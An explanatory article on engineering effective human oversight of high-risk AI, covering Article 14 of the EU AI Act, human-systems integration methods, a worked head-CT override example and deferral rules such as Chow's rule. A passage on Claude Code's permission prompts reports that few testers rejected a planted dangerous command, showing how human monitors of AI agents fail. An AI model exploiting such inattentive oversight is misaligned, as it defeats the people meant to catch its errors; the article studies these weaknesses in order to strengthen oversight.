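# Human-systems integration for high-risk AI: the engineering requirements of effective human oversight

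## What makes human oversight effective and not ceremonial

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means formally assigning people, called overseers, to monitor an AI system and intervene when its outputs threaten to cause harm. Lawmakers ask for it mostly where errors can do serious harm, as in medicine, hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Human-systems integration (HSI) is the engineering practice of designing, testing and maintaining a system together with the people who use and supervise it. HSI engineers treat the overseer as much a part of the design as the software, with a task, a workload and limits.

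Psychologists and engineers have studied for decades how people supervise automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on that work and warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, read 41 policy documents from around the world and found frequent calls for human discretion over automated decisions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that he also found little evidence that people can reliably provide this safeguard.

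### One objection, two outcomes

In a hypothetical example adapted from Gaube and colleagues, a regional radiology service uses an AI tool to find bleeding on computed tomography (CT) scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions on each scan and gives a probability of haemorrhage. Radiologists and emergency clinicians read the images and make decisions under time pressure. A senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that can follow a change in patients or equipment. The main risks are a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and unnecessary treatment.

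One night the tool rates a scan as clear. The radiologist on duty is a reviewer, meaning an overseer who judges individual cases. She sees a thin layer of blood under the skull and presses "disagree".

Suppose a radiologist sees bleeding that an AI tool missed on a scan. In a binding set-up, her finding replaces the tool's result in the report, so the emergency team reads that the patient is bleeding. In a logging set-up, the software also waits for her click, but it sends out the tool's result whichever button she presses and records her objection in an audit file that someone opens at the end of the quarter. The hospital can truthfully say that a radiologist is "in the loop" in both set-ups, even though her decision changes the report only in the first.

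A human input is pivotal if changing it would have changed the outcome. In the binding set-up, the reviewer's objection is pivotal. Her agreement would have been pivotal too, because it would have let the wrong result through. Oversight is ceremonial when a person is present or signs off but cannot, or in practice does not, change outcomes. The logging set-up is ceremonial because nothing she presses is pivotal. The binding set-up can also become ceremonial if its reviewers agree with the tool on every scan, whether or not the tool is right.

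Effective oversight measurably reduces the likelihood or severity of harm from the AI system. A reviewer who works case by case must change outcomes to do this, but changing outcomes isn't enough. For example, a radiologist who keeps overruling correct AI results changes the outcome each time but makes care worse.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents usually describe oversight by the overseer's position. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name three approaches. With a human in the loop, the process can't produce a decision until a person has contributed. With a human on the loop, the system produces decisions by default, and a person can prevent, modify or override them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in running AI systems, gives roughly the same definition in causal terms. With a human in command,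 a person oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides whether and when to use it.

An engineer cannot tell from any of these names what the person can change. The radiologist in the logging set-up is in the loop in the strict sense, since no report goes out without her click, yet she cannot influence what the report contains. A colleague on the loop who could recall a wrong report within a minute would protect patients better.

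*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) presents a measure of how much of an outcome is due to the person and how much to the machine. For some configurations, if timing is ignored, the human share is the same whether the person is in the loop or on the loop, because the same model of information flow describes both. When the person and the machine have similar preferences about errors, the share depends mainly on their relative abilities. A radiologist working with a far more accurate tool may therefore contribute little on average, even if her override works perfectly. But if the few results she changes are missed bleeds, the reduction in harm can be large.

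### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be mitigating risk, and ask what a person needs to do that. They arrive at four conditions: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The logging set-up doesn't give the overseer this ability. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for actions that only seem to influence the system, such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or taking steps that the workplace ignores by default. An option can be real but unattractive, as when the radiologist can correct a report only by telephoning the emergency department at three in the morning. She has causal power, though the design discourages her from using it.

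Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the tool starts to miss small bleeds in the scanner's images. If nobody tells the radiologist and the scores on her screen show as much confidence as before, she has no reason to press the override button, even though it works.

An overseer has self-control if she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow it through. A reviewer at the end of a night shift, after hundreds of clear scans, may look straight at a bleed and not register it. Sterz and colleagues treat this as more than a personal lapse, because oversight itself becomes ineffective when the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

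An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake. If a hospital pays radiologists by the number of scans they close and demands a written justification for disagreeing with the AI but not for agreeing, some will let a doubtful result stand. Sterz and colleagues similarly worry that accountability, though it can make people more attentive, can also deter them from overrides they expect to have trouble explaining.

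On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness consists of moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The radiologist in the logging set-up is therefore not morally responsible for the missed bleed, regardless of her job description. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes the same gap as one between role responsibility, the duties for which an organisation holds a person to account, and causal responsibility, the person's own contribution to the outcome. An overseer who has role responsibility but little causal responsibility can be blamed for a design she could not influence.

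The four conditions are a conceptual proposal, and Sterz and colleagues concede that establishing which design features support which condition will take considerable empirical research. They also say that effectiveness comes in degrees, and they leave open how much of it a given setting needs. The list is most useful to engineers for finding faults, since oversight is ineffective if any one condition is missing.

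### Judging oversight by the harm it prevents

A hospital could conclude that its radiologists meet all four conditions and still find that patients fare no better. Gaube and colleagues include the outcome in their definition of human oversight, which they describe as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

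Oversight is "deliberate" only if somebody has assigned the role and trained the person for it, so a lucky catch by a passing colleague does not count. Gaube and colleagues add that oversight is often distributed among several people. In the CT service, the radiologist corrects tonight's report. The clinical safety officer notices over several weeks that the misses cluster on one scanner, and the clinical lead suspends the tool for that scanner's images. A compliance officer may use patients' reports to demand retraining. An override button helps only the radiologist. When a tool fails in the same way every night, somebody must also be able to see the pattern and have the power to act on it.

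The definition allows for three aims, each more demanding than the one before:

- Handover: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The tool cannot process a scan that the patient's movement has blurred, so it passes the case to the radiologist, who must know enough about the situation to take it on safely.
- Error detection: a person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. The tool rates a bleeding patient's scan as clear, and nothing prompts the radiologist to doubt it. Success depends on whether the error is detectable, whether she is able to detect it, and whether her intervention works.
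- Synergy: a person intervenes on wrong outputs and relies on right ones, up to the point where the two together outperform either alone. Here oversight must also limit the harm that human intervention itself can do.

A service should state whether it claims handover or synergy, because the two claims need different evidence. A hospital can support a claim of handover by showing that the tool passes on the scans it cannot read and that radiologists take them over in time. To support a claim of synergy, it would have to compare radiologists using the tool with radiologists alone and the tool alone. In the research that Sterz and colleagues review, operators have caught machine errors in several studies, but critics find no reliable way to combine people and systems so that the pair decides better than either alone.

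### What Article 14 requires

The leading legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim, set out in paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires the oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider either builds these measures into the product or specifies them for the deployer, here the hospital, to carry out.

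Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Point (a) is to understand the system's capacities and limitations properly and to monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies. Engineers must work out how much understanding is enough and what a monitoring display has to contain. Sterz and colleagues note that the paragraph never mentions the system's input, although a radiologist can hardly judge a result without knowing that the tool received only half of the images.
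- Point (b) is to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, in place of one's own checking. The text asks for awareness and does not say what should follow if awareness fails to change behaviour. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the list singles out one bias and omits exhaustion and motivation.
- Point (c) is to interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist. Somebody still has to establish what a haemorrhage probability of 30% means for the patient on the table.
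- Point (d) is to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A supplier of the logging set-up might argue that the radiologist remains free to disregard the result in her own mind. That reading sits badly with the aim in paragraph 2, but point (d) does not specify how far an override must reach, how fast, or which other systems must obey it.
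- Point (e) is to intervene in the operation or to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state, a condition in which it can stop or wait without causing harm. This is the most concrete item, and it is still incomplete. If the tool also sorts the queue, then stopping it leaves unread scans in some order, and one of those patients may be bleeding.

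The paragraph thus requires abilities but does not specify how to produce or test them. Sterz and colleagues read "effectively" in paragraph 1 as a minimum threshold but find no definition of it in the Act. Compliance with technical standards creates only a presumption of conformity, so courts may have to decide case by case. Three of the four conditions have counterparts in the law, partly through Article 26(2), which requires deployers to give overseers competence, training, authority and support. The fourth, fitting intentions, has little direct equivalent.

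Article 14 does not yet apply. The amending regulation of July 2026, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the same dates.

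The rules normally apply to the CT tool from 2 August 2028. Most diagnostic imaging software needs an outside conformity assessment as a medical device, and the law firm note Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that this automatically makes it high-risk. However, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including those of Article 14, where product law protects people equally well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. A tool already on the market when the rules begin to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

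### Mistaken assumptions about human involvement

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the authority that supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve assumptions that can make an arrangement look safer than it is. Two concern the technology: that a system will stay within the conditions its designers foresaw, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven concern the interaction:

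- automation does not influence human judgement;
- a decision is not automated if a person supervises it;
- the overseer has the authority to decide;
- people and machines work better together;
- the means of override are adequate;
- explanations of the system's outputs improve oversight;
- oversight can make up for a defective system.

The remaining three are that overseers know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that their intentions fit the role.

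Several of the cases the EDPS cites match the failures in the CT service. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could formally override it, but they lacked causal power in practice. They had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices for welfare recipients. They had the power to object, but targets that rewarded volume gave them an incentive not to use it, and many passed notices without proper review.

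These examples do not show how often oversight fails in this way. They do support a cautious rule that the EDPS proposes for systems that only make recommendations. Under this rule, if people rely heavily on the recommendations, the deployer should presume that the decision is automated and arrange effective oversight accordingly. A hospital whose radiologists almost never depart from the CT tool's recommendations would have to plan as if the tool were reporting on its own.

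## How human-systems integration turns an oversight duty into requirements

Under Article 14, a radiologist must be able to override the CT tool's output, but nobody can test that duty as written. HSI engineers turn such duties into requirements, which are statements about the system and its users that a tester can show to be true or false.

### Origins in defence, nuclear power and aviation

HSI developed in fields where design faults can kill people and are expensive to correct later. It is compulsory in US military procurement. The *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, 2022) explains how Defense Department programme managers should practise it, from the first statement of users' needs until the system's disposal. Their aims are the best total performance and the lowest total cost of ownership, which includes staffing,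 training and maintenance. By the guidebook's formula, "system = hardware + software + human", a system fails if its tired user cannot work it, even if the software runs perfectly.

In nuclear power, accidents supplied the motive. Studies of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and other accidents showed that poor control rooms, procedures and training had contributed significantly. US rules now demand a control room that reflects state-of-the-art human factors principles. The regulator's staff check designs against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, known as NUREG-0711, whose third revision dates from 2012. (The nuclear industry uses the initials HSI for "human-system interface", meaning the alarms, displays and controls.)

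Aviation authorities are similarly strict. Gaube and colleagues report that certifying air traffic control software requires formal verification, hazard analysis and extensive safety documentation. System changes often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them.

### What HSI covers

The Defense Department divides HSI into seven domains. Manpower is the number of people a system needs, such as how many radiologists must be on duty overnight. Personnel covers the abilities those people must have, and training covers how they acquire and keep those abilities. Human factors engineering fits displays, controls and tasks to what people can perceive, remember and do. Habitability covers living and working conditions such as lighting, noise and sleeping quarters, while safety and occupational health covers accidents, injury and illness. The last domain,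 force protection and survivability, is mostly irrelevant to a hospital.

Each of these domains already had specialists, and HSI adds the job of tracing how a decision in one affects the others. Suppose the hospital expects the CT tool to save time and removes one radiologist from the night rota. The hospital needs fewer staff, but the remaining radiologist has more scans to read, less time for each, and no colleague to ask about a doubtful one. An engineer who looked only at the tool's screen would miss this. In its guidebook, the Defense Department also asks for studies of which operations carry the highest risk of skill decay, which may appear only years after the purchase.

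### From concept of use to monitoring

The table below shows how the process would apply to an oversight arrangement and lists the related parts of NUREG-0711. Engineers go through the steps more than once because they often have to revisit an earlier decision after a failed trial.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Related parts of NUREG-0711 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of use | Users, workplace, experience with earlier systems | A description of who uses the system, for what and in which conditions | Operating experience review |
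| Function allocation | Everything the service must do | An assignment of each function to people, machines or both, with reasons | Functional requirements analysis and function allocation |
| Task analysis | The functions that people perform | Tasks, with the information, controls, time and staff they need | Task analysis; staffing and qualifications; important human actions |
| Requirements | Task needs and human limits | Statements that a tester can check | Interface design; procedures; training |
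| Prototype trials | Requirements and draft designs | Better designs and corrected requirements | Tests during interface design |
| Verification | The finished system and trained users | Evidence that it works, and a list of faults | Verification and validation; design implementation |
| Monitoring in service | Logs, incident reports, news of changes | Evidence that the test results still hold, or a reason to reopen the design | Human performance monitoring |

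Engineers develop the concept of use by watching people at work and interviewing them. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, gives an example of what happens without this step. A deep-learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, was about as accurate as human specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers found the social and environmental causes only when they studied the system in the field. In the CT service, a few nights of observation might show that emergency doctors look at the tool's rating long before the radiologist's report arrives. An override that corrects only the report would then come too late.

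Function allocation decides what is left for people to do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes five levels of automation, which could look like this in the CT service:

- Manual control: the radiologist reads every scan without the tool.
- Shared operation: the tool measures the volume of blood and the radiologist does the rest.
- Operation by consent: the tool re-sorts the reading queue when the radiologist tells it to, and she watches the result.
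- Operation by exception: the tool reports on its own, except in situations defined in advance, such as scans taken after brain surgery.
- Fully automatic operation: the tool reports every scan.

The regulator's guidance favours automation where an action must be very fast, very precise or repeated many times. If something has to happen within seconds of a pump failing, a machine should probably do it, because operators are unlikely to notice the failure and respond in time. People should handle functions that depend on knowledge and judgement. They should also handle some functions just to prevent boredom and stay aware of the plant's condition, in case they have to take over.

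The same reasoning can rule out a form of oversight. If a wrong output causes harm within a second, no reviewer can prevent it by overriding individual outputs. The engineers must then slow the process down, restrict what the machine may do, or find another safeguard, because assigning a reviewer anyway would provide oversight in name only.

Task analysis breaks each human function into steps. To override a false "clear", a radiologist must notice the bleed, compare it with the tool's rating, enter her own finding and confirm that it has reached the people treating the patient. For each step, the engineers record the information and controls she needs, the time available and the conditions in which she works. They also list likely errors, such as failing to open the scan (omission), correcting the wrong patient's result (commission) or failing to notice that she has done so (recovery). Human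 reliability analysts estimate the probability of such errors. The analysis also reveals that the radiologist cannot confirm that her correction has arrived unless the screen shows it.

These findings become requirements. The Defense Department's guidebook says a programme's capability documents should state any requirement for a human in the loop, and gives "manual override" as an example. On its own, that phrase is as vague as the duty in Article 14. The guidebook is more helpful on cognitive requirements, which engineers typically express as response times.

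Prototype trials should begin early, while the design is still easy to change. A mock-up with no AI behind it is enough to count the clicks an override takes. It might also show that radiologists never use the override button, because they have always corrected reports by editing the text. The engineers could then treat an edited finding as an override, which would probably work better than retraining the radiologists.

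The nuclear regulator expects three separate evaluations for verification. The first checks that the interface provides everything identified as necessary in the task analysis. The second checks the interface against human factors guidelines, such as those on legibility. In the third, integrated system validation, staff operate the complete system in performance-based tests. A CT tool with a large, clear override button could pass the first two and fail the third because radiologists on a busy night don't notice the bleeds.

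Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use. In the nuclear model, it is meant to ensure that the conclusions of the validation remain true and that later changes don't reduce safety. The regulator also wants function allocations kept up to date until the plant closes. For the hospital, a new scanner, a software update or a smaller night team would each be a reason to revisit the original decisions.

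### What the nuclear model adds

The Defense Department wrote its guidebook for people who buy systems and must balance performance against cost, whereas NUREG-0711 is for government reviewers who judge how somebody else's design affects safety. An applicant therefore submits a plan or a summary of results for each part of the process, and the reviewers may inspect its list of unresolved problems. NUREG-0711 isn't legally binding, but it describes the evidence the regulator's staff will look for.

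The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also requires applicants to use both risk calculations and engineering analysis to identify the human actions that matter most to safety, and to give those actions the most attention. A hospital could do the same. Treatment may start too late if the tool wrongly rates a bleeding patient's scan as clear, while a radiologist loses a few minutes if it flags a healthy patient. Both errors need an override, but the hospital should focus most of its design and testing effort on missed bleeds.

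Applicants must also study earlier designs before settling their own, and interview the staff who operate them about failures, alarms, procedures and training. A hospital can do this with little effort by asking radiologists elsewhere what goes wrong with the same tool.

### Where machine learning strains the process

The National Academies' 2022 report found that engineers had seldom applied HSI to teams of people and AI. Much AI development took place in research laboratories or in industries, such as consumer apps and cars, where HSI was uncommon. The report also found that developers often ignored good HSI practice, seldom analysed the context of use, and had little guidance on keeping performance resilient at the limits of an AI system's competence.

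The committee also saw a problem with requirements themselves, because most methods for writing them assume software that behaves the same way every time. Even if such software performs badly, it does so consistently, so engineers can establish when it meets a requirement. A machine-learning system, however, can fail on data that differ only slightly from its training data, and its users may suddenly have to do work that nobody planned for. In the CT service, the system might no longer meet in June a requirement that the hospital verified in March, because technicians have since changed the scanner's settings.

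The committee therefore proposed several additions. Users should be able to see the limits of the system's competence. Organisations should track changes that affect its results, decide when it needs retraining, keep a repository of unexpected behaviour, and identify which later processes would suffer if the AI failed. For the US Air Force, which uses AI in many systems, the committee recommended a dedicated AI maintenance workforce, like the one for aircraft.

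Much of this rests on the judgement of the committee, which called for research on how to state acceptable uncertainty in a requirement. The committee did cite a 2021 study of successful machine-learning tools in healthcare, whose developers had worked iteratively with users. Because the study covered only successes, it can't show how many failed projects did the same, but together with the Thai case it supports field trials before a hospital relies on a tool.

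### Human Readiness Levels

Engineers use Technology Readiness Levels, a scale created at NASA in the 1970s, to rate how far a technology has progressed from basic research to a finished product. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's standard 400-2021 defines a parallel scale of nine Human Readiness Levels, which rates how ready a system is for safe and effective human use.

At levels 1 to 3, developers research the people concerned, then develop concepts and requirements based on that research. At levels 4 to 6, they try out designs, starting with models and partial tasks and ending with realistic simulations. At levels 7 to 9, they test the system with representative users in its real setting, approve it, and monitor how the people and the system perform in operation.

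The US Defense Department announced that it had adopted the scale in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, 2025). Chris DeLuca, the department's director of specialty engineering, said it had previously been unable to quantify how mature HSI was in its programmes. According to the announcement, a system should advance on the technology and human readiness scales together. A large gap between them is a warning. The retinopathy system would probably have scored well on technology and poorly on human readiness when it reached the Thai clinics.

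A buyer can use the scale to ask a supplier for evidence of who tried the tool, on what tasks and in what setting. The scale is less useful for judging oversight, because a single number for the whole system can hide one weak task. For example, radiologists might find a tool easy to read but be unable to correct its results.

### A template for assigning oversight

An HSI team also needs to record who oversees what. Gaube and colleagues offer an architecture with two main layers. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, its users and their organisation. The oversight layer contains the oversight task, its personnel, their organisation and any supporting technology, such as a warning system.

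They further divide the oversight layer into a real-time layer for correcting single outputs, a systemic layer for patterns across many cases, and a compliance layer for enforcing regulations and contracts. In each layer, overseers repeatedly monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they can also pass a problem to another layer. The layers consist of roles, so one person may hold several. The radiologist uses the tool in the task layer and oversees it in the real-time layer, and has to find time for both.

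In the accompanying template, a team describes every part of both layers, including the abilities, authority, responsibilities and intentions of personnel. For technology, the team also describes how the oversight tools can fail, such as when a warning system receives its data too late. A further form covers the monitoring loop, including which signals overseers receive and how often they check them.

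Small groups of the paper's authors tried the template on four examples: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head CT. In the hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. Poor sound quality leads to transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager checks individual cases, a technician monitors results for groups of applicants, and compliance officers assess possible discrimination.

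When the group wrote down roles and decision thresholds, it found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. Under the completed form, both the technician and the compliance officers can stop the scoring module at their own discretion. If scores fall for one group of applicants, the technician might wait for a ruling on fairness while the compliance officers wait for a technical diagnosis. Naming one person who must act, and the threshold at which they must do so, would prevent this.

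The exercise suggests that the template helps people notice such gaps on paper. It doesn't show that using the template reduces accidents or finds more faults than an ordinary design review. The template also leaves its users to set figures such as time limits. In the head CT example, radiologists decide for themselves whether to accept, reject or ignore an output. Interventions are "immediate and case-specific", but without a time limit a tester could not say whether a correction that took four minutes was immediate.

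### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards such as ISO/IEC 42105, an international document on human oversight of AI systems, might eventually fill in some of the missing detail. DIN's *Information technology* (2025), the German standards body's catalogue entry, lists it as a draft open for public comment until 16 February 2026, and BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is the British entry for the same draft. The document was in final production in June 2026, but neither entry shows a published edition. Its title includes the word "guidance", so it will probably recommend practices rather than require them.

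The European draft is prEN 18229-3, the third part of a series on trustworthy AI. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists it as a draft for comment, dated 30 July 2026. Older descriptions place human oversight in prEN 18229-1, so anyone preparing for the AI Act should check which part a document refers to.

According to its abstract, CEN/CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* contains requirements as well as terminology, concepts and guidance. It applies to every sector and is meant mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Its main audience is therefore the supplier of a finished tool rather than the hospital that buys it. A document for all sectors is unlikely to specify how fast a correction to a head CT result must arrive.

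The public entries contain no clauses from either document, so we can't tell from them whether the drafts define "effective" oversight, limit how much effort an override can take, or prescribe a test. For now, the supplier and the hospital have to write those details themselves.

### Eight requirements for one override

Criterion 36 of *Statement 10*, a set of criteria for Australian government agencies, requires agencies to define a pathway for timely intervention, override or "auditable system takeover" by authorised users, and to link each control to the risk it reduces. Here the main risk is that a patient with a bleed goes untreated because the tool rated the scan as clear.

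The figures in this example are invented, but a hospital could derive its own in the same way. Suppose the tool's rating appears on the emergency department's screen immediately and the radiologist's report follows. The hospital has observed that emergency doctors never act on a rating in the first five minutes after it appears. The radiologist needs up to four minutes after the rating appears to finish reading the scan, which leaves 60 seconds for a correction. The hospital allows 15 seconds to enter the correction and 30 seconds to deliver it, and keeps 15 seconds in reserve.

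1. Who: every radiologist on the reporting rota can override the tool's rating of any scan they are reading, without another person's approval. A tester logs in under each staff role and checks that radiologists have this power and unauthorised staff do not.
2. Number of actions: an override takes at most two actions from the image, and no more than accepting the rating takes. A tester counts them.
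3. Time to enter: at the end of a night shift, radiologists complete those actions within 15 seconds of deciding to override, in at least 95% of trials. A tester times a representative group of them.
4. Effect downstream: the radiologist's finding replaces the tool's rating in the report, in the reading queue and on the emergency department's screen. A tester overrides a rating and looks in all three places.
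5. Time to deliver: the replacement reaches all three within 30 seconds, even at the busiest hour. A tester measures the delay under that load.
6. Duration: the override remains in force until an authorised radiologist changes it. A tester runs the tool again on the same scan, then installs an update, and checks that neither restores the old rating.
7. Failed delivery: if any of the three systems has not confirmed receipt within 30 seconds, the radiologist sees a warning and the emergency department's telephone number. A tester disconnects each system in turn.
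8. Record: the system stores both findings, the radiologist's identity, the time, the tool's version and each confirmation of receipt. The clinical safety officer can retrieve the record by the next working day. A tester asks the officer to do so.

The logging set-up from the earlier example could satisfy the second and eighth requirements, since clicking "disagree" is quick and leaves a record. It would fail the fourth on the first test scan, because the tool's rating would still be on the emergency department's screen.

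The requirements on this list divide the work between the supplier and the hospital. The supplier can build the override function, but only the hospital can decide who is on the rota and train them. Delivering a correction depends on both, because it has to pass from the supplier's software into the hospital's systems. If the contract leaves this connection to "integration at a later stage", the fourth, fifth and seventh requirements may not be met.

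Sometimes the overseer will not have enough time to intervene. If emergency doctors act on a rating within two minutes and the radiologist needs four to read the scan, a faster button cannot help. The hospital would have to return to function allocation and, for example, hide every "clear" rating from the emergency department until a radiologist has read the scan. That would protect patients from false "clear" ratings but delay correct ones.

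All eight requirements apply only after a radiologist has opened the scan and seen the bleed. If the tool moves scans it labels "clear" to the bottom of the queue, she may not open this one until morning.

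## Choosing which cases reach a person, and in what order

The CT service needs a selector to choose which scans reviewers open and which they open first. The selector may be a simple rule or a second model. It can flag a case for a reviewer to look at, or defer it, which hands the decision to a person.

Suppose the CT service handles 2,000 scans a day and the tool gets 20 of them wrong. The tool reports on its own unless the selector picks a scan for a person to review.

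### Reviewing everything

If a person checked every result, a reviewer would see every error but might not notice it. Of every 100 results, 99 would be correct, and reviewers who almost never find a mistake may stop looking for one. At six minutes a scan, checking everything would also take 200 hours a day, or about 29 reviewers working seven hours each.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, since most requests are probably harmless.

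The company therefore hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, changed the text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so real users may be more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

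Users do reject other requests, including 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans probably come up less often than single commands and show more about where the work is heading, which may be why users read them more closely.

### Confidence thresholds

A cheaper method is to send reviewers only the scans on which the tool is least confident. Chow's rule, named after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, gives the best threshold if the tool's probabilities are accurate. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and handing the case to a person costs c. If p_max(x) is the probability of the likeliest answer for scan x, then giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − p_max(x). Deferring is the better choice when c is no higher than that. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in this form:

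defer if p_max(x) ≤ 1 − c; otherwise give the likeliest answer.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2. With these values, the CT tool would report "bleed" when the probability of a bleed is above 80%, report "clear" when it is below 20%, and defer the cases in between.

That setting would be dangerous in a hospital because it treats both kinds of error as equally bad. The tool would report every scan with a 15% probability of bleeding as clear, although about one in seven of those patients has a bleed. If missing a bleed is 500 times as bad as having to review a scan, the tool should report "clear" only when the probability of a bleed is below 1 in 500, or 0.2%. Many more scans would then need a reviewer.

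The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are significantly wrong. Its main weakness is therefore confident errors. After a change of scanner, for example, the tool may give a bleeding patient a 0.1% probability of a bleed, and even the stricter threshold would let that result through.

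Recent tests on language models suggest how common this is. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a model got about 89 of 1,218 test prompts wrong. Deferring the least confident 20% of answers removed about 64 of these errors and left 25. The most confident 35% contained no errors. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a weaker result, in which the least confident fifth contained only half of the errors and 2% of the most confident tenth were still wrong. The percentages won't carry over to a CT tool, but in these tests, sending the least confident fifth of answers to review missed between a quarter and a half of the errors.

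Deferral can also change how people judge the cases they receive. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians who used AI predictions to assess patients for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For some participants, the system withheld a set of predictions, most of them wrong. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more disease. The researchers chose which predictions to withhold by checking them against the right answers. A real selector wouldn't have those answers and would sometimes withhold predictions it should have shown.

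### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold takes no account of whether the person would do any better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, propose training two functions together: a classifier h, which gives an answer, and a rejector r, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. They measure the errors of the whole system:

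L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here y is the right answer, m is the expert's answer, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The first term counts the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps (r = 0), and the second counts the expert's errors on the cases it hands over (r = 1). E takes the average over all cases. The system makes the fewest errors under this rule:

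defer if p_max(x) ≤ the probability that the expert is right about x.

Chow's rule is the special case in which the penalty for deferring, c, is the same for every case. This rule and the learned rule can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose that, for scans taken after brain surgery, the tool is right 90% of the time and the radiologist 98%. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 leaves these scans to the tool, because 90% is above the 80% threshold, while the learned rule defers them to the radiologist. For scans blurred by movement, suppose the tool is right 70% of the time and the radiologist 65%. Chow's rule defers these, although the radiologist would do slightly worse. Since both are often wrong on blurred scans, the hospital should probably repeat them.

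Training the two functions together can also improve the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag describe a classifier too simple to fit two groups of patients at once. If engineers train it alone, it does badly on both groups, but if they train it with an expert who is excellent on one group, it can specialise in the other.

The method needs many cases with both the radiologist's own decision and the right answer. If those answers come from the same radiologists' reports, the system can't learn from bleeds they missed. The tool's confident errors also remain a problem, because the rule still relies on the tool's estimated probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on images, hateful posts and chest X-rays, but the experts for the X-rays were simulated. In the test of 1,218 prompts, a learned deferral rule did no better than a plain confidence threshold.

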